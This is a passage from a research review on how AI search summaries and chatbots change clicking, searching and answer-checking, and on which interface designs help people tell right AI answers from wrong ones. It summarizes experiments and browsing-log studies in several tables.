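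PPC Land reports that Google criticized the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Chapekis and colleagues did not control who saw a summary. Longer queries and questions are more likely to produce one, and people might click less after such queries even without a summary. But the differences in clicking remained after the researchers adjusted for features of the query and each person's habits.

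The field experiment also suggests that comparing different queries introduces little error, at least in its sample. Among people who saw Google as usual, there were 0.38 clicks per search on pages with a summary and 0.63 on pages without one, a 40% gap. The gap in the randomized comparison was 38%.

The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers reran the searches in April instead of capturing the results pages people originally saw, and Google may have written a different summary the second time, or none. They also collected only the first three sources from each summary, so they would have missed clicks on any others.

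Agarwal and Sen found that people used the sources somewhat more. In an article about the revised paper, they report that links inside the summaries received about 8% of all clicks. That is about 3 clicks per 100 summaries if the 8% covers only searches with a summary, or about 10 if it covers every search. Even at the higher figure, people open no sources for at least nine in ten summaries. Citations still make people trust an answer slightly more, even if they never follow them.

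### A newspaper's own AI answers

An AI answer doesn't always reduce how much people read. In October and November 2024, the Washington Post tested an AI answer on its website's search page. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the records of 37,561 readers. Of these, 26,639 saw ordinary search results from the newspaper's archive. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of results below an AI answer that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles.

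This is what readers did immediately after a search:

| Next action | Ordinary results | With AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article from the ordinary results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened an article that the AI answer cited | 0% | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

Readers opened an article after 53% of searches without the AI answer and 46% of searches with it (the sum of the first two rows). So the AI answer replaced some of the reading after a search, as on Google. But readers who had it searched 29% more often, and over the whole period they opened about 5% more articles per person.

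Readers seem much more willing to open cited sources on the newspaper's website than on Google, but 14.3% is probably too high. The researchers counted an article as cited if an AI answer had mentioned it earlier in the session, so the second row would include someone who ignored the answer and clicked the same article in the ordinary results. Readers had also come to the site presumably to read the news, and every source was an article from a publication they had chosen.

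The extra searches could mean that a good answer prompted new questions or that a poor one forced people to try again. Lee and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to Google. A second search on the Post's website gives the Post another chance to interest the reader in an article, while a second search on Google may lead only to another summary.

The paper reports that readers with the AI answer consumed 82% more information, but this figure counts every answer that appeared on the screen as consumed and gives a short answer as much weight as a whole article. Measured in words, the increase was 14%, again assuming that people read everything they opened or saw. Time is a better guide to how much people read. With the AI answer, the average reader spent 167 seconds on search pages, up from 105 without it, and 323 seconds on articles, up from 304. So people seem to have read the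 answers without spending less time on articles.

The Post ran the experiment itself and did not disclose how its software assigned readers to the two groups. The groups differed slightly before the first search, though adjusting for the difference hardly changed the results.

### What a missing click means

Most zero-click searches on pages with an AI Overview would probably have ended without a click anyway. In the revised experiment, among searches that produced a summary, 73% ended without a click when people could see the summary and 54% when they couldn't. If summaries never prompt extra clicks, they account for 19 of every 73 zero-click searches, or about a quarter. The rest include searches where people found what they needed in the short extracts below the links, clicked an ad, reworded their search or gave up.

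A missing click also reveals little about whether someone checked the answer. Suppose four people ask Google whether melatonin helps with jet lag, see the same summary and click nothing:

| What the person did | Relied on the summary? | Checked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the summary and took melatonin that night | Yes | No |
| Skipped the summary and read the extract from a health service's page | No | No need to |
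| Compared the summary with the extracts from three results | Yes | Yes, briefly |
| Doubted the summary and asked a pharmacist the next day | Not yet | Yes, offline |

A browsing log records all four the same way, as a search with no clicks. Only the first person believed an answer without checking it, and that answer may well have been right.

Clicks also don't always show that a reader is checking the summary. Lee and colleagues note that a reader may open an article to verify an answer, get more detail or fill a gap. An ordinary search result may also not be one of the summary's sources. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the accompanying first page of results.

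A click log can show the maximum share of visits that lead directly to checking a summary against its cited sources, because that check requires reading a cited page. If people open a cited source after only 1% of visits, then at most about 1% of visits lead directly to that check. This limit doesn't apply to comparing the summary with other things people know or can see.

More detailed logs could separate some of the other cases. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* recorded which part of the page was on the screen and when, as well as clicks and satisfaction. Such data could help distinguish a summary someone scrolled past from one they stopped to read. But a satisfied reader may still have a wrong answer, so researchers would also need to check the summaries for accuracy. They could then test whether people click more often when the summary is wrong.

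## Does using chat change how people search later?

People who start using chat regularly seem to make fewer conventional searches several months later, but it is unclear how much of the drop is due to chat. There is very little evidence on whether they search differently when they do use a search engine.

Suppose the traveler asks a chat system about melatonin and gets a useful answer. That experience could affect later searching in three ways:

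| Possible effect | What the traveler does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A shift within one session | Asks the chat the next question too, a few minutes later | Observations from one small laboratory study |
| A lasting fall in the number of searches | Makes fewer Google searches a week, months later | Three studies of browsing records, covering about 7,400 people or households that took up chat |
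| A change in how they search | Types longer queries into Google, opens fewer pages or compares fewer sources | Almost none |

These effects don't have to occur together. Someone could take half their questions to chat and still look up the other half on Google the same way as before.

The evidence that people shift toward chat within one session comes from the Regensburg study, in which some people used the chat more after it had given them a direct answer. According to *Can You Tell Me?*, this indicates that search behavior can change. But each person answered only four questions, and nobody followed them afterward, so they may have gone back to Google the next day. The researchers also didn't control who had a good experience with the chat. A study could test the effect properly by randomly giving people a good or a poor chat answer to the first question and recording whether they use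 chat or search for the second.

### Households that took up ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on the number of searches comes from the November 2026 version of the paper by Shi and colleagues. They followed 45,386 US households on desktop computers from October 2024 through July 2025. They counted each load of a Google, Bing or Yahoo results page as one search, including repeat loads of the same page.

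The analysis covers 1,008 households that adopted ChatGPT, meaning that they used it in three consecutive weeks. The first of those weeks is the adoption date.

Comparing each household's searches before and after adoption would mix up the effect of ChatGPT with everything else that changed over those months, such as school holidays. The researchers therefore compared adopters with households that adopted later. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

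1. Household A adopts ChatGPT in January. In the week before, it makes 35 searches. Household B, which will adopt in June, makes 33 searches that same week.
2. Ten weeks later, A makes 30 searches. B, which still hasn't adopted, makes 36.
3. A's searches have fallen by 5 and B's have risen by 3, so the estimated change for A is 8 fewer searches.
4. The researchers do this for every group of households that adopted in the same week, and for every week that follows. They then average the results by the number of weeks since adoption.

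Household B drops out of the comparison once it adopts. The comparison excludes households that never adopt, because they may differ from adopters in many other ways.

These are the estimated changes in weekly searches:

| Weeks since adoption | All adopters | Adopted before February 5, 2025 | Adopted on or after February 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | +8.84 | +12.98 | +6.17 |
| 4 to 19 | −5.73 | −0.52 | −14.78 |
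| 20 to 30 | −13.80 | −13.72 | Not reported |

(The −0.52 could easily be due to chance.)

Adopters had averaged about 35 searches a week before adopting, so 13.80 fewer is a drop of about 39%. That drop is measured against households that had not yet adopted, so a household's own count may have fallen by less, as A's did in the example. The margin of error is wide, from about 5 to 23 fewer searches a week, or 13% to 65%.

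The table splits adopters at February 5 because OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to people without accounts that day. Anyone who adopted from then on could use ChatGPT to search the web from the first week. Their conventional searches fell sooner than those of earlier adopters, which suggests that chat replaces more searches when it can search the web.

That comparison is shaky, though. The researchers could follow only 54 of the later adopters to week 19. When they used the same 54 households throughout, the gap between earlier and later adopters over weeks 0 to 19 shrank from about 13 searches a week to 7.5 and was no longer statistically significant. In the main analysis, the two groups also differed before adoption by more than chance would easily explain (p = .023).

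### Why it matters that people choose when to start

Comparing households that have started using ChatGPT with households that start later controls for changes that affect everyone, such as holidays, but not for changes in a household's own life that led it to try ChatGPT when it did.

Shi and colleagues describe their estimates as changes that accompany ChatGPT adoption and do not claim that adoption caused them, because a change in someone's circumstances could produce the same pattern. For example, someone who loses a job in January might start writing applications with ChatGPT and also search Google more to look up employers. In June they might start a new job, spend the day at an office computer that Comscore doesn't record, and search less at home than they did before losing the old job. Their recorded searches would rise at adoption and later fall below their old level, even if ChatGPT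 had not replaced any searches.

The definition of adoption may also explain part of the early rise. A household counts as an adopter only if it uses ChatGPT three weeks in a row, which excludes households that were away from the computer for any of those weeks, such as those on vacation.

A similar problem arises over minutes instead of months. In *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, Ai (2026) looked at chat answers that people received shortly after browsing the web, which were 4.5% of all answers in the data. Searches were already increasing in the half hour before these answers, and they followed a similar pattern around comparable moments with no chat answer. Counting searches only from the chat answer onward would therefore attribute to it searches that people were going to make anyway. Ai's employer, Scrunch AI, sells brands visibility in chat answers, so the finding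 does not favor its commercial interests.

### A change that households did not choose

Shi and colleagues ran a stronger test using the date when people without accounts got ChatGPT Search. OpenAI set that date, so households could not time it to suit a job hunt or a new project.

The study looked at 945 households that had used ChatGPT before February 5, but only without an account, and so gained web search that day. It compared them with 429 households that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. Because the Gemini households had also tried an AI system, they help to show how searching would have changed without the new feature. The comparison covers the 18 weeks before the change and the 25 weeks after it.

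| Households | Change in weekly ChatGPT sessions | Change in weekly conventional searches |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.117 | 0.00 |
| Had searched little (up to 18.5 times a week) | +0.109 | −3.71 |
| Had searched more | +0.127 | +2.88 |

Overall, the study found no detectable change in conventional searches. The margin of error runs from almost four fewer searches a week to almost four more, so a modest change in either direction is still possible.

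Households that had searched little made 3.71 fewer searches a week, a fall of about 36%. Households that had searched more increased their searches, but that increase could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = .038).

This is better evidence than the study of adopters that chat reduces searching, but I would not put much weight on the 36%. Shi and colleagues chose how to split the two groups after trying alternatives, so they call their statistical tests exploratory. The size of the fall also depends on the baseline. The estimate was 3.71 compared with the single week before the change, and 2.81, or about 27%, compared with all 18 earlier weeks, which was still significant.

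The two columns of the table are also hard to reconcile. Households that had searched little made 3.71 fewer searches and had 0.109 more ChatGPT sessions, or about 34 fewer searches for each extra session. That is a lot, even though people may load several results pages to answer one question and may have used ChatGPT differently in sessions they would have had anyway.

The most likely explanation is that the session count misses most of what these households did. The researchers identify a session by the request a browser sends when it opens a conversation, and they say in their appendix that people without accounts send a negligible number of these requests. Some of the recorded increase may therefore just be people creating accounts. Either way, we can't work out from the two figures how many searches a ChatGPT session replaces.

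Shi and colleagues suggest that only light searchers may cut back because they search for different things than heavier searchers do. Before the change, a larger share of light searchers' clicks from search engines went to online tools, such as math solvers, and a smaller share went to social media. ChatGPT can solve an equation, but someone who wants to watch a YouTube video still has to go to YouTube.

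After the change, visits from search engines to online tools fell by an estimated 46% across all the households. But when all 18 earlier weeks are used as the baseline, the estimated fall is only 10%, and the true fall could be zero. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

### Why one study finds a rise and another a fall

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, found that people searched less after taking up chat. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, found a short-lived rise and concluded that chat can complement search. Much of the disagreement comes from how long they followed people:

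| Study | When people took up chat | First weeks | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla and colleagues | December 2022 to December 2023 | +18.4 searches a week (weeks 0 to 2) | No detectable change in weeks 3 to 19, then −7.1 a week (weeks 20 to 47) |
| Gholami and colleagues | August 2023 to January 2024 | A rise | A gradual decline up to week 12, when the study ends |
| Shi and colleagues | From late October 2024 to July 2025 | +8.84 a week (weeks 0 to 3) | −5.73 a week (weeks 4 to 19), then −13.80 (weeks 20 to 30) |

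Gholami and colleagues may have stopped too early to see a lasting fall. Padilla and colleagues would also have found a rise and no lasting fall if they had stopped at week 12. Gholami and colleagues' estimates for weeks 8 to 12 are also so imprecise that they draw no firm conclusion about searching.

Gholami and colleagues also found that people visited a wider range of websites after taking up chat, and this increase lasted longer than the rise in searches. They suggest that chat may help people discover new sites, or that people may take up chat when they have a complicated task that requires many sites anyway. The second possibility would also explain why people made more searches in weeks when they used chat more.

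UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes Padilla and colleagues' result as five months in which "nothing happened", followed by a decline. That leaves out an early rise of 18.4 searches a week over a baseline of 32.7. Visits to email, shopping and news sites also seemed to rise in those weeks, so people were probably using their computers more in general.

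Padilla and colleagues interpret the delay before searching fell as time people spent learning what chat is good for. They also argue that the delay makes other causes unlikely, because another cause would have to leave searching unchanged for months and then cut it sharply. But the job hunt described above could produce roughly that pattern.

Their check for a general fall in computer use is also inconclusive. They report that visits to email, shopping and news sites did not change significantly, but their estimate for weeks 20 to 47 is a fall larger than the entire earlier level of visits, with an even larger margin of error. When they adjusted for these visits, the estimated fall in searches shrank from 9.7 to 7.1 a week, so less computer use may explain part of the fall.

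Searches fell by about 22% in Padilla and colleagues' study and 39% in Shi and colleagues' later one. The margins of error overlap heavily, running from less than 1% to 43% in the first study and from 13% to 65% in the second, so the true effect may not have grown at all now that chat can search the web.

The three studies are less independent than they look, because all of them draw on Comscore's desktop records and require three consecutive weeks of use. They therefore share the same gaps, including all phone use. However, Iannelli and Ai cite a large study that compared the same users before and after they took up chat and found no drop in searching.

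Google's total number of queries can grow even when ChatGPT adopters search less. Only 1,361 of the 45,386 households in Shi and colleagues' panel used ChatGPT three weeks in a row. If those households had searched as much as everyone else, a 39% fall would have cut the panel's total by only about 1%. The share of households that used Google in a given month stayed at about 49% throughout, so there is no sign that many gave it up.

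The slow decline also suggests that a two-week experiment, like the one that hid AI Overviews, could miss an effect on how often people search.

### How often ChatGPT sends people to websites

People who ask ChatGPT a question instead of searching Google will probably open fewer web pages. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visits to outside websites from it, compared with 9.6% of households that used Google.

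The two percentages use different units. Google's is per query, meaning a single search, while ChatGPT's is per session, which covers everything a household does in one conversation until more than an hour passes between visits. A session may include dozens of questions. If someone asks ChatGPT ten questions about a trip to Japan and opens one hotel's website, that counts as one session with a referral. Typing the same ten questions into Google and clicking once would count as ten queries, nine of them without a referral.

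ChatGPT's rate is even lower when measured per message. In July 2025, the one month with good records of messages, people with accounts followed a link after 1.3% of the messages they sent. But a message isn't quite like a Google query either, since it may just be a request like "make it shorter".

People also use the two services for different things. Someone who types "facebook" into Google is bound to click a link, while someone who asks ChatGPT to polish a cover letter has no reason to. Shi and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing sessions and queries that took place while people were browsing similar kinds of websites. The gap hardly changed, but the surrounding websites are only a rough guide to the task.

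The 5.4% figure may also be too low. The paper counts 168,111 visits from ChatGPT to outside websites. If they all came from the 5.4% of sessions with a referral, those sessions would have produced seven to eight visits each on average. Some of the visits may have come from conversations that the session count missed.

The rate was 13.6% when people were also browsing sites for software developers and 9.5% when they were browsing brands' own shopping sites. It rose over time, from about 2.6% a month to a peak of about 6.7%. The records end in July 2025, so current rates may be different.

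### Do people search differently afterward?

A low referral rate shows that people open few pages while using chat. A change in search habits would mean that they open fewer pages when they next use Google, which the referral rate doesn't measure.

Browsing records are a poor way to detect whether using chat changes how people search, because chat also affects which questions reach the search engine. Suppose someone used to ask Google ten long questions a week and look up ten websites by name. If they now ask ChatGPT the ten questions instead, their average Google query becomes much shorter, even though the way they do each kind of search may not have changed.

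Padilla and colleagues provide the closest thing to evidence on query style. This is how each type of search changed 20 to 47 weeks after people took up chat:

| Type of search | Weekly searches before | Change | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a question word, such as "how" | 3.78 | −1.26 | −33% |
| Long (roughly six words or more) | 6.63 | −2.47 | −37% |
| Short (one or two words) | 5.03 | −1.47 | −29% |
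| Only the name of a website | 0.80 | −0.24 | −30% |
| The name of a website and other words | 1.50 | −0.41 | −27% |

(The types overlap, and the percentages follow from the paper's figures.)

In the table, searches for only a website's name fell by about as much as other searches in percentage terms. That fall was not statistically significant, but people made so few of these searches that even a 30% drop is hard to detect. The table therefore doesn't support the clear contrast drawn by the paper, which says that these searches did not decline, and by UCLA Anderson Review, which concludes that people kept using search engines "as an address book" but stopped asking them questions.

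The table also shows no sign that using chat makes people write longer search engine queries. Long queries made up about 20% of people's searches before they started using chat and, by these estimates, about 16% afterward, perhaps because people took their longest questions to chat.

UCLA Anderson Review also reports data from the analytics firm Datos showing that search queries in general are getting longer, with the fastest growth among those of six to nine words. The Review suggests that people now phrase searches as if they were prompting a chatbot. This may be right, but the data don't separate chat users from other people. Google's own AI answers may also encourage longer queries, even among people who have never used ChatGPT.

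Some people seem to adapt their wording to the tool they are using, while others keep their old habits. In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, people wrote significantly longer queries with ChatGPT than with Google. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) compared what employees typed into an older workplace search tool and a newer one with generative AI. Queries were hardly any longer in the newer tool, and queries of one or two words remained the norm in both. This study shows a search habit carrying over to AI rather than chat changing how people search, but it suggests that people don't quickly change how they type.

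The evidence on how many pages people open is even weaker. In Padilla and colleagues' study, visits to websites from search engines stayed at about 22 a week while searches fell by 22%. The margin of error on the number of visits is about 11 in either direction, so people may have opened either more or fewer pages per search after taking up chat. If these estimates are accurate, they opened more, perhaps because they now used Google mainly when they wanted a web page.

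There seems to be no experiment or long-term study of whether using chat makes people check less when they later use a search engine. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that people searched less once they stopped double-checking chat answers on the web. Padilla and colleagues' records can't confirm this, because they don't show what people asked the chat or whether a later search was meant to check the answer.

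The diary study in *Learning by Chatting?* comes closest to the experiment that is needed. The researchers randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google for eight days, and the two groups worked very differently:

| Mentioned in the diary entry | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a narrow, specific query | 33% | 4% |
| Browsed without a specific question in mind | 9% | 44% |
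| Chose information by how credible it seemed | 0% | 31% |
| Checked something against another source | 3% | 19% |

These differences arose while people were using their assigned tool. If everyone had used Google for the same tasks in a second week, the researchers could have seen whether the ChatGPT group still compared fewer sources. Giving both groups the same tasks would also have solved the problem with browsing records, because chat could no longer affect which questions reached the search engine.

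Such a study would have to last months to match the browsing records, in which the fall in searches took up to 20 weeks to appear. It would also need many more people, because only 14 of the 40 assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google completed the eight days, and even more would probably drop out of a longer study.

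## Which interface designs help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones?

The best-supported design shows people source material to compare with an answer. Most other designs make people faster or more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A useful design has to widen the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose a warning above every chat answer cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 40%. If acceptance of right answers also falls from 90% to 70%, the gap is still 30 points, and the warning has only made people more suspicious of all answers. A friendlier layout that raises both figures equally doesn't widen the gap either. A fair test also has to report how long people take, because few will use a design that doubles their reading to catch an occasional error.

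### A chat assistant that won't give the answer

*Can You Tell Me?* describes a chat assistant designed to support people's own judgment. The assistant introduces itself as a "Digital Literacy Copilot" and asks how the person would find a reliable source or test a claim, rather than answering the question for them. It teaches lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sites say, and a routine called SIFT (stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, trace the claim to its origin).

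The researchers randomly assigned 261 people to three interfaces. The first showed ordinary search results, the second added an AI summary above them, and the third added the summary and the assistant. Each person answered one of the Regensburg study's questions about antioxidants, melatonin or traction. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the summaries and was instructed to give the wrong answer whenever someone searched for the answer directly.

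| | Results only (88 people) | Wrong summary (81) | Wrong summary and assistant (92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Searches per person | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Results opened per person | 1.70 | 1.21 | 0.69 |

The wrong summary clearly made people less accurate. The assistant may have undone some of the harm, but the nine-point difference between the last two groups could be due to chance (p is about 0.24 before adjusting for the question).

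People with the assistant were nearly 14 points less accurate than people who had only search results. The difference had a p-value of .043, which missed the stricter threshold of .0125 that the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses. The paper says the two groups matched, which is generous given the size of the gap.

People with the assistant read less, although it was meant to get them to read more. The paper reports no significant difference in the number of results viewed, but its averages seem to leave out everyone who opened none. The last row of the table includes them. People with the assistant spent about three minutes talking to it, usually before they searched, and may then have had little patience left for web pages.

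More reading might not have helped much with the questions about antioxidants and traction. Across all three groups, 89.4% of people were right about melatonin, where the answer is "yes", but only 41.7% were right about antioxidants and 32.6% about traction. In the search results, extracts supporting only "yes" were about twice as common as those supporting only "no". When people first clicked on an extract supporting only "yes", they chose "yes" 96.9% of the time. General advice about checking sources doesn't mention that search results about treatments lean toward "yes".

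Of the 92 people who had the assistant, 89 used it. Some liked being questioned, and one said, "It made me think rather than just searching without thinking." Others wanted an ordinary chatbot. The paper's title comes from a participant who asked the assistant for the answer. Another complained, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

This experiment can't show whether the assistant widens the acceptance gap. The summaries never gave a right answer to the health question, so an assistant that made people doubt everything would also have done well.

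### Steering a choice or teaching a skill

A nudge changes how options appear so that people are more likely to choose well. For example, a search engine could put a Cochrane review at the top of the results for "melatonin jet lag" or add a reliability label to it. A boost teaches a skill that people can use elsewhere, such as adding "systematic review" to a health query.

Nudges require little effort from users, but their effects tend to fade when the designer removes them, and they can mislead people if the designer chooses badly. Boosts leave people freer to decide for themselves and could have lasting effects, but people have to learn a skill and remember to use it.

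The assistant in *Can You Tell Me?* is a boost. Its main advantage over a nudge is that the skill might last, but the study didn't test this, because each person did only one task, with the assistant still on the screen. To test it, the researchers would have to bring people back later and give them a new question without the assistant.

The same team tried a lighter boost with conventional search and no AI answers. In *Seek and You Shall Find*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave 170 people one health question each. For 74 of them, short tips appeared beside the results at set moments. One suggested better search terms after the first query, and another recommended comparing sources when the person returned from a web page.

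People with the tips made 75% more searches and viewed twice as many results (2.64 vs. 1.30), but they were no more accurate (73.0% vs. 73.2%). They did slightly better on the harder questions and slightly worse on the easy ones, which everyone without tips got right. The researchers suggest the extra searching may have led some people to second-guess correct answers. The researchers do not report how much time the extra searching took.

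### Full articles, passages or an AI explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information for judging whether an AI answer is true. They showed 162 people 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an AI-written explanation.

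| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | About 91% | About 84% | About 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | About 26% | About 19% | About 60% |
| Acceptance gap | About 65 points | About 65 points | About 39 points |

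(The last three rows follow from the published averages and the 30% error rate.)

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. People who read explanations accepted far more wrong answers, but they offset this by rejecting almost no right ones. People did as well with the passages as with the full article, and took 28% less time.

Explanations might have worked better if they had come from an AI that really checked the answers. The researchers told people that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify it. The passages also made wrong answers easier to spot than they would on many real questions, because some of those answers were far off. One, for instance, moved a Scottish study to Canada, which a single paragraph can disprove. The researchers also left out articles for which people had hardly opened the supporting information,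 so the results apply to people who look at it.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern when people fact-checked sentences from Gemini's answers (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). The researchers tested ten forms of help from an AI that searched the web. On the sentences this AI was least sure about, its search results and quotations helped people when it was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. When people also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they followed it too often.

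As people gained practice, however, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and help that pushed people toward a verdict became harmful. Single-session experiments may therefore overstate how useful a design is in regular use.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

In chat, sources usually appear as links that people have to open. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested such links in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions using prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. People could open the links but were not supposed to do their own searches.

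| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 0.97 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 1.07 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 1.32 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 1.37 |

The gap starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones.

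Adding sources to a bare answer widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones by about 16 points, and people took roughly 20 seconds longer. Adding explanations mainly made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People caught the most errors when they had sources and no explanation. But if these acceptance rates stayed the same, people would get more answers right overall with both sources and explanations than with sources alone once the chat was right more than about 57% of the time.

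Of the 308 people who had links, 189 opened none. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Opening a source may not fully explain this difference, because people chose whether to look, and even those who looked were usually misled. These links were real and mostly accurate, but invalid citations can also raise trust, so adding links without checking them could backfire.

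Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

The researchers suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them. The idea is promising, but the evidence comes from only three questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so we don't know whether highlighting a minor slip would make people reject a correct answer.

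An interface could also ask the chat the same question several times and show where its answers differ. In a smaller study for the same paper, one of 16 people noticed that ChatGPT had given two dates for Tesla's first car, questioned it further and reached the right answer. But follow-up questions rarely helped, as people kept their original answer in 44 of 47 tasks and became more confident in 19 of the 47. Comparing answers also can't reveal an error that the chat makes every time.

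### Pointing to the evidence

Interfaces can also take people straight to the relevant part of a source. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that does this for web agents, AI systems that browse websites for the user. People's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 96.4% when the agent was right and from 60.7% to 67.9% when it was wrong. They also checked answers more efficiently.

A good design should produce improvements like these on both kinds of answer, but the overall gain was not statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with 56 answers per version, so the gain would be only four more correct answers.

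Highlighting key facts in the question and the chat's answer worked less well. In an experiment with 63 students, *HoT* (2025) found that highlights cut the time people took to judge an answer from 62 to 47 seconds. With highlights, people accepted 84.5% of right answers, compared with 78.8% without them. But they also accepted 45.2% of wrong answers, compared with 27.8%, so the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 51 points to 39.

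*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed what a task required and what the AI had assumed. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, so the extra confidence was unwarranted.

### Marking uncertainty

In Kim and colleagues' earlier experiment, adding "I'm not sure" to some answers helped people resist wrong ones. More detailed signals might help more, because they could show which part of an answer to check.

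*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and half were wrong. People could open the links in an answer or search Google before deciding.

| How the interface showed uncertainty | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31 points |
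| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 22 points |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30 points |
| Color behind uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31 points |

None of the displays widened the gap, and the differences between the gaps could be due to chance. Coloring uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The scores for each step discouraged checking. People who saw them opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. One participant said they didn't need to verify the answer because the AI had summarized all the key information.

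Poor signals may be part of the reason, because models are often confident when they are wrong. The researchers kept these confident errors to reflect how the methods work in practice. Better estimates might improve the results, but finer detail alone did not help.

Stronger warnings have a similar problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person experiment that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), highlighting uncertain words and withholding the direct answer also often slow people down.

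### Asking the chat for the studies

Asking the chat for supporting studies worked the one time someone tried it in the Regensburg study, but Mayerhofer and colleagues left open whether it works in general.

Chat systems that search the web now rarely invent studies. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues asked three such systems for the studies behind 20 medical questions (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, 2026). The 720 responses included 23 invented references, all from Claude Sonnet 5, and 7,676 that matched real studies.

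The bigger problem is what the chat leaves out. The researchers compared each response with the studies that experts had included in a new Cochrane review of the same question. The average response contained 39.2% of them:

| Chat system | Share of the review's studies found | Average number of studies listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.1% | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.0% | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.3% | 3.9 |

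The chat systems favored large trials, which often provide stronger evidence. But a person who reads four real studies that agree could easily miss others that disagree.

Asking for a systematic review might work better than asking for individual studies, because experts have already searched for and weighed the studies in a review. Liu and colleagues told the chat systems not to use reviews, so their experiment doesn't test this. The experiment also had no users, so it can't show whether seeing the studies helps people judge the answer.

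### Prompting a check at the moment of doubt

An interface could suggest a check only when there is reason to doubt the answer. Relying on people to notice that reason themselves is risky. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that some users check when a result looks "suspicious", so they may not check when an error is hard to spot.

Bink and colleagues instead tested search tips triggered by a timer. If someone had not opened a result within 20 seconds of their first search, a message explained why they should. It appeared for 47 of the 74 people. But not opening a result for 20 seconds is a poor sign of doubt, since a person may be reading the extracts carefully or may already have a good answer.

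The AI's own uncertainty may be a better trigger. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking AI 50 times on each sentence and used how often its verdicts agreed as a measure of confidence. The AI judged 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which its verdicts agreed least. People working without AI help judged 71.3% of those 280 correctly.

When people judged only these doubtful sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI had found. The human judgments combine several people's votes, so one person checking alone would probably gain less. Still, people had to check only about 15% of the sentences, and they didn't have to sense which answers were wrong, which the people in *The Decision to Verify* could not reliably do.

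### When errors become rare

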